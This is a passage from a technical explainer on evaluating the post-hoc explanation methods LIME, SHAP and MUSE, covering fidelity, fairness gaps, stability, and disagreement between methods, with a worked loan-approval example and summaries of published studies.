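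The third study compared MUSE with LIME. Early discussions with a few people suggested that they couldn't answer such questions with LIME, because a LIME explanation doesn't specify which other cases it applies to. The researchers therefore showed 12 people both kinds of explanation and asked which they would rather use for these questions, and all 12 chose MUSE. That is a fair result for questions about groups of patients, which LIME was not designed to answer, but it doesn't show which method better explains one patient's prediction. None of the 2019 experiments included SHAP.

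### Later tests of MUSE

In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) tested MUSE on single predictions. They used the public LIME software but wrote their own version of MUSE from its published description. To explain a case, they extracted the MUSE rules that it satisfied. The table gives the range of fidelity scores across black-box models.

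| Data | MUSE | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.86–0.88 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Reoffending risk (Compas) | 0.86–0.87 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.81–0.83 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Three text datasets | 0.72–0.75 | 0.83–0.86 |

MUSE did worst on text, probably because Apriori keeps only conditions that occur frequently. The most common words in a collection of documents are usually poor clues to what any one document is about, and more informative words may fall below the frequency threshold. Moradi and Samwald's own method instead starts from conditions strongly associated with a label, even if they are rare.

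Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 researchers and postgraduates in AI and related fields to rate explanations of individual predictions from 1 to 5. MUSE averaged 1.74, LIME 2.83 and their own method 3.41. Even on tabular data, MUSE averaged only 2.24. The 12 people who all preferred MUSE to LIME had a different task, so the two results need not conflict. When a reader wants one person's prediction explained, most of a MUSE explanation is about other people. Both results also come from researchers comparing their own method with rivals, and a reimplementation may differ from the original in ways that affect its scores.

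*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), which Lakkaraju co-wrote to introduce a newer method, ROPE, does include SHAP in its comparison. The researchers built explanations of a neural network on data from one place, such as one state's courts, then measured the explanations' fidelity on data from another. For LIME and SHAP, they picked a few representative explanations and applied the nearest one to each case.

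| Data | LIME | SHAP | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.59 |
| High school | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Diabetes | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.79 → 0.61 |

MUSE lost 21% to 23% of its fidelity, more than LIME or SHAP on every dataset. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* suggests that this is because MUSE, unlike the other two, relies entirely on the original data. For example, the homeowner rules are perfect for the bank's current applicants, but would start to fail if the bank opened a branch in a city where people with little debt usually rent.

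ROPE searches for explanations that keep their fidelity under the worst of a range of changes to the data. The fidelity of its best rule-based version fell by 3% to 7% when the data changed, and was slightly higher than MUSE's on the original data. A bank that can't use ROPE can at least measure a MUSE explanation's fidelity again whenever its applicants change.

### Groups with weights instead of rules

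MUSE's rules give the model's label for a group of cases but don't rank the features by how much they matter in that group. Several later methods also divide cases into groups, but they give each group a list of feature weights, as LIME and SHAP do for a single case.

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) proposes a method called E-Map. It starts with a box that spans the full range of every feature and computes a local explanation at each corner. If these explanations differ too much, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. It then merges boxes with similar explanations. For a model of heart disease with three features (age, cholesterol and a heart-rhythm reading), this produced four regions. Cholesterol had the largest weight in one region, and the heart-rhythm reading did in another. A box has 2^d corners for d features, so the method is practical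 only for a few features at a time.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that MUSE suits yes-or-no and categorical features better than numeric ones, which can require rules for many combinations of ranges. In their study, 10 students used both MUSE and E-Map explanations. They predicted the model's labels 8.5% more accurately with MUSE, but were 46% more accurate with E-Map at naming the main features in a region. The feature-naming comparison favours E-Map, because LIME supplied the correct answers and E-Map's weights approximate LIME's. Only three of the 10 students found E-Map easier to understand. The study suggests that rules are better for predicting the model's decisions and weights are better for finding out what drives them.

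*Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, by Gao, Wang and colleagues, presents GIME, which lets the user choose how many explanations to receive. GIME alternates between fitting a linear formula to each group of cases and adjusting which cases belong to which group. For a model of cars' fuel consumption, it found four groups, including American cars with many cylinders and Japanese cars with small engines. Gao and colleagues asked five people to match new cars to the right explanation and then predict the model's output. They predicted correctly 92% of the time with GIME and 80% with the best alternative, a difference of three answers out of 25. The comparison did not include MUSE.

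Other methods try to make groups easier to compare. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, arrange explanations in a tree, with single cases at the leaves and the whole model at the root, so a reader can choose how much detail to see. *Incremental XAI* (2024) argues that MUSE's groups are hard to remember and relate to one another because each may use different features. Its method explains the largest group in full and describes each smaller group only by how it differs from the largest.

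Averaging ordinary SHAP values within a group can carry over information from outside it, such as the loan model's +0.075 for low debt among applicants without a stable income. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, address this by recomputing the attributions using only the group's own members as background data. If we do this for the 50 applicants without a stable income, every attribution becomes 0. For the 50 with a stable income, debt gets +0.3 or −0.3 and income gets 0. This matches how the model treats the two groups. (Any average for the second group has to ignore the signs, or the debt values would cancel out.)

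CohEx also has to find the groups. It starts with random ones, recomputes the attributions within each, regroups the cases to put neighbours with similar attributions together, and repeats. To test it, Meng and colleagues changed a model's behaviour outside each group and measured how much the group's explanation changed. Ideally, it would not change at all. On a model of bicycle rentals, CohEx's explanations changed about a fifth as much as those of the best alternative. But the groups varied between runs. On a scale where 100% means identical groups every time, CohEx scored 44%, compared with 100% for a method that splits the data with a tree.

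CohEx defines each group by a central case and includes the cases closest to it, so someone still has to describe the group in words. Meng and colleagues suggest using rules for this in future work. MUSE's outer conditions already provide such descriptions, so it is more practical when staff need to know exactly which applicants a statement covers.

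## Checking whether the explanation matches the model

Fidelity is the usual check on whether an explanation describes the model correctly. LIME, SHAP and MUSE each have their own version of it, measured on different inputs, so scores can't be compared across methods.

| Method | Usual check | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | R² of the fitted line | Probes, weighted by closeness to the case |
| SHAP | Attributions plus the average equal the model's output | The explained case only |
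| MUSE | Share of cases where the rules give the model's label | Real cases in a dataset |

### The same explanation on different inputs

An R² of 1 means the line fits perfectly, 0 means it does no better than giving every case the average score, and a negative R² means it does worse. The table compares the line's R² on LIME's probes with its R² on the bank's 100 real applicants, all counted equally.

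| Kernel width | R² on the weighted probes | R² on the 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | −1.31 |

The width of 0.5 gives the best description of our applicant but a poor one of everyone else. For people with neither a stable income nor low debt, the line predicts −0.35, while the model gives 0.1. This error is acceptable in an explanation of one applicant, as long as nobody applies the explanation to others. At a width of 0.25, the line matches the model's score for the applicant almost perfectly, but the low R² shows that the fit failed.

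The assessment also depends on the measure used. The default line has an R² of only 0.78 on the 100 applicants, but it gives all of them the correct label when the bank applies its cut-off of 0.5.

A good R² on probes also doesn't guarantee a good fit on real cases near the one explained. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's probes with the most similar real documents for 717 newsgroup posts. With samples of 20, a statistical test distinguished the probes from the real documents for every post. For 515 of the posts, the model's outputs on the two samples also differed detectably.

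Rahnama and Boström also judged LIME's fidelity to be little better than random, and worse for images. Their score was 1 / (1 + the gap between the model's output and the explanation's). This can't fall below 0.5 when both outputs are probabilities, so it is hard to tell how bad the fit was. Their samples also had at most 500 probes each, while the original LIME tests on reviews used 15,000.

The alternative is to test the line on real cases near the one being explained. *LEAFAGE* (2018), which proposes a rival method based on examples and feature weights, did this with held-out cases. Both methods beat a baseline that always predicted the most common label. LIME did better than the rival method when the black box was linear and worse when it was nonlinear.

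SHAP values add up to the right total by design, so an exact sum doesn't show that the total is divided correctly among the features. The sum would be just as exact if homeowner were assigned our applicant's whole 0.55. It also can't be used to detect a poor estimate, because KernelSHAP makes its linear model match the prediction however few coalitions it samples.

The sum also doesn't show what the model does with similar cases. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) measured agreement separately at the explained image and in its close surroundings. SHAP scored about as well as narrow-kernel LIME at the image itself, but worse than medium-kernel LIME in the surroundings.

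MUSE's fidelity is easier to interpret, but it differs from the disagreement count that MUSE uses while searching for rules. That count covers only the cases that match a rule. An explanation with no rules therefore has zero disagreements, even though its default label, "decline", is wrong for 25 of the bank's 100 applicants. For this reason, Lakkaraju and colleagues report fidelity over all cases, including those that get the default label.

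### Perfect fidelity with the wrong features

Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as 1 minus the average disagreement between explanation and model, where each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that an explanation can have a fidelity of 1 while using entirely different features from the model. The proof needs only two features, x₁ and x₂:

- x₁ follows a bell curve centred on 0, and x₂ always equals x₁.
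- The model returns 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
- The explanation returns 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The model and the explanation can disagree only when one feature is negative and the other isn't, which never happens, so the average disagreement is 0. In the proof, x₂ stands for a feature that people think the model shouldn't use, such as race, and x₁ for one they expect it to use. Debt and homeowner are related in the same way, so MUSE could not choose between its two sets of rules for the loan model.

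The features don't have to be identical. A misleading explanation with high fidelity can exist whenever the other features are enough to reconstruct the omitted one, at least approximately. For example, a person's postcode may largely reveal their race. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that the disagreement between such an explanation and the model is at most

a + 2b + c

Here a is the disagreement between the model and its best simple explanation, which may use any feature. The term b is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that uses only acceptable features. If the omitted feature is easy to reconstruct, b is small. The term c is the fidelity lost by also restricting the *explanation* of the substitute to acceptable features. It should be close to zero, since the substitute doesn't use the other features.

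The bound holds because if two models disagree about a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. The best explanation of the original model therefore disagrees with the substitute in at most a + b of cases. The best acceptable explanation of the substitute does at most c worse, so it disagrees with the substitute in at most a + b + c of cases. Comparing it with the original model instead adds at most another b, for a total of at most a + 2b + c.

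Suppose a is 2%, b is 3% and c is 1%. Then there is an explanation that never mentions race and agrees with the model in at least 91% of cases, even though the model uses race. A reader who accepts any explanation with more than 90% agreement would accept this one.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also demonstrated this on data from about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their black box was a set of rules that used race and gender, so they knew what a correct explanation should include. On held-out cases, an explanation that mentioned race and gender had a fidelity of 98.9%, while two that omitted them had 98.2% and 97.3%. A reader could not tell from these figures which explanations had left out something important.

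High fidelity on real cases is therefore not evidence that a model ignores a feature. Similarly, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that without causal assumptions, no post hoc method that works with any model can establish from observed data that explanations are fair.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

An explanation with high average fidelity can still match the model poorly for some of the people it covers. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets and measured fidelity separately by sex or race. The table gives their results for LIME explanations of the neural networks, in percentage points of label agreement.

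| Prediction | Groups | Worst group, below the overall figure | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so checking it alone would not have revealed the large gaps. For logistic regressions, fidelity for the worst group was never more than 2.0 points below the overall figure, probably because LIME's straight-line formulas suit a model that is close to linear.

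The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. In the income data, the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the overall figure and 20.6 points below the other sex, so it must make up about two thirds of the people.

SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, but only because its sum is exact for every person. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues kept just some of the features, as people often do to shorten an explanation. They didn't test MUSE, but they tested two other kinds of surrogate that describe the whole model at once. With these surrogates, the worst group in the bar exam data was 11.5 and 13.5 points below the overall figure. MUSE also fits one set of rules to everyone, so it could plausibly have the same problem.

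A surrogate can make an unequal model look fair when its fidelity differs between groups. For example, the crude surrogate from the start, which approves everyone with a stable income, has a fidelity of 100% for homeowners and 50% for everyone else.

| | Homeowners approved | Others approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Crude surrogate | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, a surrogate misstates the gap between two groups by exactly the difference between its average errors for each group, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Here the surrogate is correct on average for homeowners and 50 points too high on average for everyone else, so it misses the whole 50-point gap.

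Training the surrogates differently helped only sometimes. Retraining LIME's linear model with extra copies of the probes it first got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the training data did little to reduce the gaps for decision trees, and in one case made the gap much larger.

Gaps also remained after the researchers retrained the black boxes to treat groups more equally. In the intensive-care data, the gap in label agreement fell to 0.6 points or less when both the model and the surrogate used only ten features that carried almost no information about sex. Many banks and hospitals couldn't restrict their models that much without losing accuracy.

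### When the data change

Fidelity can also fall when the mix of applicants changes, even if the model and the explanation stay the same. The crude surrogate disagrees with the model only about people with a stable income and high debt, who make up a quarter of the bank's applicants. If their share rose to half, the surrogate's fidelity would drop from 75% to 50%.

A change in correlations is harder to spot, because each feature on its own can look the same as before. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* uses the two formulas from Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof as an example. The formulas agree on every case while x₁ and x₂ are equal, but they would agree only half the time if the two features became independent.

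Besides running the tests on real data covered in the last section, the researchers generated artificial datasets so they could change one property at a time. When they changed the correlations, MUSE again lost the most fidelity, followed closely by LIME and SHAP. When they changed the features' averages or spreads, LIME and SHAP lost much less fidelity than MUSE.

In the artificial test, however, the researchers assigned the training labels at random, so the neural network had no real pattern to learn. The size of the losses may be different for models that predict something, so the results on real data are the better guide.

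The same paper also compared the contents of the explanations, rather than their outputs, with those of the black boxes. The researchers used black boxes that were logistic regressions or sets of rules, and built the explanations from the shifted data. LIME's and SHAP's coefficients were further from the true ones than ROPE's, and MUSE recovered fewer of the true rules. This kind of test can catch an explanation that uses the wrong features, but it only works on models that people can already read.

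Some explanations are hard to check. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, show that the number of cases needed to check a method grows with the number of different explanations it can give. A MUSE explanation with four rules puts many applicants under each rule, so the bank can count how often each rule matches the model's decision. If the bank recorded income to the penny, almost every applicant could have a different set of SHAP values, and the bank would have no other applicants with the same explanation to compare.

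### Removing and restoring features

Another way to test a feature attribution is to remove or restore features in order of their ranked importance and record the model's output after each step. A *deletion test* removes the features one by one, starting with the most important. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

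For our applicant, suppose we remove a feature by setting it to 0. The table shows the average score over the three steps for four possible rankings.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, homeowner | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Income, homeowner, debt | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Debt, income, homeowner | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Homeowner, debt, income | 0.43 | 0.37 |

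Removing income already lowers the score to 0.1, so the deletion test can't show whether debt or homeowner should come second. The insertion test can separate them, because adding debt raises the score once income is back in place. It is worth running both tests and comparing the results with those for random rankings.

Both tests have the same off-distribution problem as the explanations they are meant to check. Whatever the ranking, they change debt and homeowner at different steps, so the model has to score an impossible applicant at some point. If a real model's output falls at that step, the cause may be the missing feature or the unrealistic input.

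Such tests can also favour explanations built on the same kind of artificial input. Chen and colleagues' LendingClub experiment was a deletion test that set the top-ranked features to their averages, which gave marginal SHAP a built-in advantage. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that researchers widely apply these tests to LIME and SHAP, even though the tests have "severe limitations" as measures of faithfulness.

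For text, the usual versions are *comprehensiveness*, which measures how far the model's probability drops without the important words, and *sufficiency*, which measures whether those words alone are enough for the prediction. Removing words leaves unnatural fragments, so *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) also uses "soft" versions, which partly mask the numbers representing each word in proportion to the word's importance. This avoids abrupt gaps, but the resulting input is still unlike ordinary text.

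Dhaini and colleagues used these measures to compare explanations of sentences about men and women. One of their datasets had 1,610 pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Across five language models, all six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, could show statistically significant differences in faithfulness between sentences about men and sentences about women. This was true even of models trained only on balanced data, which suggests that the explanation methods cause at least part of the difference. But a statistically significant difference can be small, and the measures themselves could react differently to the two kinds of sentence.

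### How to measure and report fidelity

1. **Use real cases that played no part in building the explanation.** For MUSE, this excludes the cases used to tune the weights as well as those used to find the rules. For LIME, use real cases close to the explained one, and decide what counts as close before looking at the results. For SHAP, don't report the exact sum as fidelity. If readers will use the attributions to predict the effect of a change, make a few realistic changes to the case and see whether the model's output moves as they would expect.
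2. **Compare the figure with a simple baseline**, such as always giving the most common label.
3. **Give a separate figure for each group that matters, with the number of cases.** In a group of 20 people, a single disagreement changes the figure by five points.
4. **State which population the cases came from and when**, and measure again when the population changes.

None of these figures shows whether the model uses a particular feature. Finding that out requires varying the feature directly.

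For the crude surrogate, the bank could write, "On 100 applicants from this year, the explanation matched the model's label for all 50 homeowners but only 25 of the 50 others, or 75% overall. Predicting 'decline' for everyone would also have matched 75%."

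## Checking whether the explanation is repeatable

If a bank runs LIME twice on the same applicant, the two explanations will differ slightly. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when we rerun the method or slightly change the case or a setting. The table shows what can change each method's explanation.

| Source of change | LIME | KernelSHAP | Exact TreeSHAP | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
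| New random draws | Yes | Yes, unless it uses every coalition | No | No probes, but ties and the choice of tuning cases can matter |
| Slightly different case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the case crosses a rule's boundary |
| Different settings | Kernel width, bins, number of probes | Background data, filling-in rule | Background data, filling-in rule | Weights, limits, frequency threshold |
| Retrained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if any labels change |

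None of the studies in this section tested MUSE, so the last column is inferred from how the method works. In the loan data, any set of rules that uses debt gets the same score as a matching set that uses homeowner instead. Something as arbitrary as the order of the columns in the data could determine which set the bank sees.

### How far random probes move a coefficient

Under the widest kernel, LIME's line for the loan model misses by 0.15 on every probe. It is too high for some combinations of answers and too low for others, and in a random sample these errors don't quite balance. Each coefficient compares two averages, one over the probes with a 1 in that column and one over those with a 0, and each average covers about half the probes. The coefficient's *standard error*, the typical size of its random variation, is therefore

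2 × 0.15 / √N = 0.3 / √N

where N is the number of probes. That is 0.03 with 100 probes and about 0.004 with the default 5,000. Halving the error takes four times as many probes.

The number of probes needed to rank features depends on how close their values are. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) treats two features as reliably ordered if their values hardly overlap across repeated runs. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, its cut-off requires a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, and two features that far apart would swap places in roughly 3% of runs.

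| Gap between two coefficients | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (income and debt) | 16 |
| 0.05 | 260 |
| 0.01 | 6,400 |
| 0.001 | 640,000 |

More features usually mean smaller gaps between neighbouring coefficients. Suppose 30 features had coefficients of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.30, and the line still missed by 0.15. With 5,000 probes, each neighbouring pair would have about a 5% chance of being in the wrong order, so a typical list would contain one or two swaps. A real model with 30 features could easily produce more swaps, because it has more interactions that a straight line would miss.

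KernelSHAP has no sampling error in the loan example, because it can use all eight coalitions and all 100 applicants. If the bank instead picked 40 applicants at random as background data, income's SHAP value would have a standard error of about 0.04 and debt's about 0.03. Debt would then rank above income in about one sample in 20. TreeSHAP with background data has the same problem, because its values are exact only for the background data it receives.

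Fixing the software's random seed makes every run identical, which is useful for record-keeping. It doesn't reduce the error, because a different seed would still give a different answer.

### How much repeated runs differ

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data where they knew which features mattered. A decision tree split the cases into six groups, and in each group three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the three features LIME ranked highest each time.

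LIME's selections varied between runs. More seriously, in several groups it mostly chose the features that the tree had used to split the data and missed the ones that mattered within the group. More runs would not have fixed this. Zhang and colleagues tried drawing probes from a range a tenth as wide in only one group, and there LIME found the right features much more often.

LIME did better on data about defendants' risk of reoffending. For each of two defendants, 50 runs consistently picked the same five features.

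More recently, Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, and counted how many features at the top of each list were reliably ordered. For a random forest, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's for every case in two of the datasets, and for 74% and 96% of cases in the other two.

A set of top features can be reliable even when their order isn't. In a dataset on customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four were clearly separate in only about 30%. Ending a list at a large gap in importance therefore makes more sense than ending it after a fixed number of features.

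*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured how much repeated explanations differed for 120 people in census data, using a random forest with 12 features. Between two runs, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.44 percentage points with LIME and 0.09 with KernelSHAP. The rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if the features are in the same order, was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. Both methods usually kept the same top three features.

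These differences are small, and the comparison favours KernelSHAP, which used about 60,000 model queries per explanation to LIME's 5,000. With 12 features, KernelSHAP could have eliminated coalition sampling error by using all 4,096 coalitions, which would have taken less than three times as many queries.

A simple check is to run the explainer several times and average the rank correlations between all pairs of runs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for LIME. Averaging the explanations from ten runs also gives a better explanation than any one of them, although a single run with ten times as many probes would do about as well.

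An explanation can be stable and still be wrong. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's coefficients for our loan applicant are far too small, yet with 5,000 probes they vary by less than 0.01 from run to run. Conti and colleagues point out that an explainer could get a perfect score on their measure by always returning the same arbitrary numbers.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP values

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give a range for each coefficient. These methods treat the line's errors as random noise and estimate its size from the probes. For the loan model under the widest kernel, their formula also gives a standard error of 0.3 / √N. The 95% interval for debt's coefficient is then about 0.24 to 0.36 with 100 probes, and 0.29 to 0.31 with 5,000.

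The formula can also estimate in advance how many probes a given precision requires. For the loan model, a margin of ±0.01 requires about 3,500. For images of handwritten fours, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the image and the precision, so a fixed default would use too many probes in some cases and too few in others.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 probes and checking whether they contained the values obtained from 10,000 probes. A 95% interval should contain the value 95% of the time. Across 13 tests, the intervals contained it between 91% and 97% of the time for BayesLIME and between 88% and 98% for BayesSHAP.

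The "true" values in this test came from running the same methods for longer, so these intervals cover only sampling error. For our applicant, debt's interval narrows around 0.3 as the number of probes grows, but that value measures something other than the effect of high debt, which would lower the model's output for the applicant by 0.6.

BayesLIME also reports how badly the line fits, and adding more probes doesn't bring this error down to zero. In the loan model it would stay at 0.15, a sign that a straight line is the wrong shape.

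Each bar in SHAP's global bar charts shows a feature's average absolute SHAP value. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for this average. However, the intervals concern the true relationship between the features and the outcome, such as repayment, and not a particular bank's model. Using a fitted model in place of the true relationship would carry the model's errors into the result, so the paper adds correction terms that remove most of this bias.

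These intervals measure uncertainty about the outcome in general that comes from having limited data. They don't apply to one applicant's attributions. The theory also assumes that any mixture of two people's features could occur, which isn't true of the loan data.

### Small changes to the case

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar cases should get similar explanations. For each case, they searched nearby for the input with the largest value of

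change in the explanation / change in the case

On a simple dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. In another test, adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's predicted probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanations greatly.

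Some of the measured change in LIME's explanations could be sampling error. Two runs on the same loan applicant, each with 5,000 probes, typically differ by about 0.006 in a coefficient. Dividing that difference by a tiny distance between two cases would make LIME look extremely sensitive. Running LIME several times on each case would show how much of the change is sampling error.

Sometimes the explanation should change between similar applicants. Suppose the bank counts an income of 20,000 or more as stable. An applicant with low debt then scores 0.9 with an income of 20,000 and 0.1 with 19,999, and income's SHAP value goes from +0.325 to −0.325. An explanation that stayed the same would hide this strange jump in the score, which the second applicant would want to know about.

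Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its quirks, while someone using it to study the world may want an explanation steadier than the model. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove a minimum level of stability for SHAP and other methods that depends on how smooth the model is.

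There is also a trade-off with how local the explanation is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for a variant of LIME, the explanation changes by at most

steepest slope of the model / (2 × spread of the probes)

for each unit of change in the case. Halving the spread doubles this limit, so probes closer to the case give a weaker guarantee of stability.

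### Changed settings and stability scores

Patel also tested a change that a data team might make without thinking about explanations. He kept the random forest fixed but grouped people's ages into three, five or ten bins and replaced each age with the middle of its bin before the model received it. KernelSHAP's attribution for age then changed by 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between two ordinary runs. LIME's attribution changed more than it did between ordinary runs when there were three bins, but not when there were five or ten.

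The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the ranking of features stayed almost the same. Someone reading only the top three features would notice no difference, but the figure given to a customer for how much their age counted would change.

Rounding gives the model a different input, and SHAP values have to add up to whatever the model now returns, so this result doesn't show that SHAP is less reliable than LIME. The comparison with ordinary variation is the most useful part of the design, because without it a researcher could easily mistake LIME's noise for an effect of the binning.

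Several recent papers measure stability with a single score, but the result depends heavily on the formula. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a score that gives more weight to changes among the top-ranked features. For LIME explanations of a random forest trained on German credit data, this score is 0.79, while a baseline with uniform weights gives 0.46.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines its score as 1 / (1 + the average change in the explanation), so the score depends on the units used. Suppose our applicant's SHAP credit for debt moved entirely to homeowner. The change, measured as ordinary distance, is 0.32, which gives a score of 0.76 and seems fairly good. If the bank expressed its scores as percentages, the same change would be 32 and the score would be 0.03. The paper does calculate separate scores for input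 noise, redundant features, model updates and shifts in the data, which are more informative than a combined figure would be.

### Equally accurate models

Retraining a model can change its explanations even if its accuracy stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The SHAP ranking was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and the two features in the least stable pair ranked in either order about equally often.

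The paper's full title states that no ranking can be "faithful, stable, and complete" when features are strongly correlated. For the loan model, a faithful ranking puts debt above homeowner for the bank's formula, but below it for the equally accurate version that uses homeowner instead. A ranking that is the same for both models would have to tie debt and homeowner, so it would be incomplete.

*The Attribution Impossibility* also tests a consensus of many models, which keeps the ranking much more stable when features are correlated. For our applicant, averaging the marginal SHAP values from the two loan models gives debt and homeowner 0.1125 each. These averages could be a sensible summary for a researcher studying repayment, but they describe neither model, and the bank used only one of the models to assess the applicant.

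Explanations that stay the same across retrained models are not always better. *Local MDI+* (2025) compares explanation methods on sets of five random forests that differ only in their seeds, and treats it as an advantage that its own method selects the most consistent features. But if the forests use different features, faithful explanations of them have to differ too.

### When two methods disagree

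For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs. All but one thought the numerical values from different methods were not comparable.

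Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only common features in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only common features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
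- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs from that set that both explanations put in the same order.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a model's gradients, meaning how steeply its output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on reoffending data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Sampling error can't explain much of this, since the SHAP values were exact and LIME used enough samples for its results to stabilize. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features, and strongest on news articles, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

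LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on images that researchers had already divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and feature agreement of 0.95.

Two random choices of five features out of seven would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a fairly high figure on the reoffending data means little. Rank agreement can understate how similar two lists are. The lists A, B, C, D, E and E, A, B, C, D contain the same features in nearly the same order, but their rank agreement is zero.

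Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a bank's model adds 0.01 to the score for every extra thousand of income, the average income is 40,000, and an applicant earns 30,000. LIME without binning gives income a positive coefficient, because more income would raise the score. SHAP gives it −0.10, because this applicant earns less than average. Sign agreement would count this as a disagreement, although both values are correct.

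Agreement between LIME and SHAP can be just as misleading. For the loan applicant with low debt but no stable income, both methods rank the features in the same order and give them the same signs. But both also give low debt a positive value, even though it has no effect on this applicant's score.

To see how people resolve disagreements between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies five pairs each. Participants chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons for preferring a method were its theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Another 23% said that LIME and SHAP were better for tables.

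Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measures such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% who used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do is therefore 12 people. That sample is too small to be strong evidence of how common the habit is, but relying on intuition is risky because it favours explanations that match what people expect of the model.

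A better approach is to check first that both methods explain the same output, use the same comparison cases and handle absent features the same way. If they do, using more probes or coalitions will show whether the difference between their explanations is sampling error. If the difference remains, the user can query the model directly. Changing our applicant's debt and homeowner answers together lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3. This test uses only combinations of answers that real applicants have.

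## Checking what conclusions the explanation supports

Suppose a loan officer has an accurate, repeatable explanation of our applicant's approval from each of the three methods. The officer might draw any of four conclusions, which need different evidence: that the applicant needed low debt to get the loan, that paying off a debt would help someone else get a loan, that the model ignores home ownership, or that people with low debt are more likely to repay.

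| Conclusion | LIME | SHAP | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result needed this feature | A hint, if the kernel is narrow and the line fits | No | A hint, for cases like those in the data |
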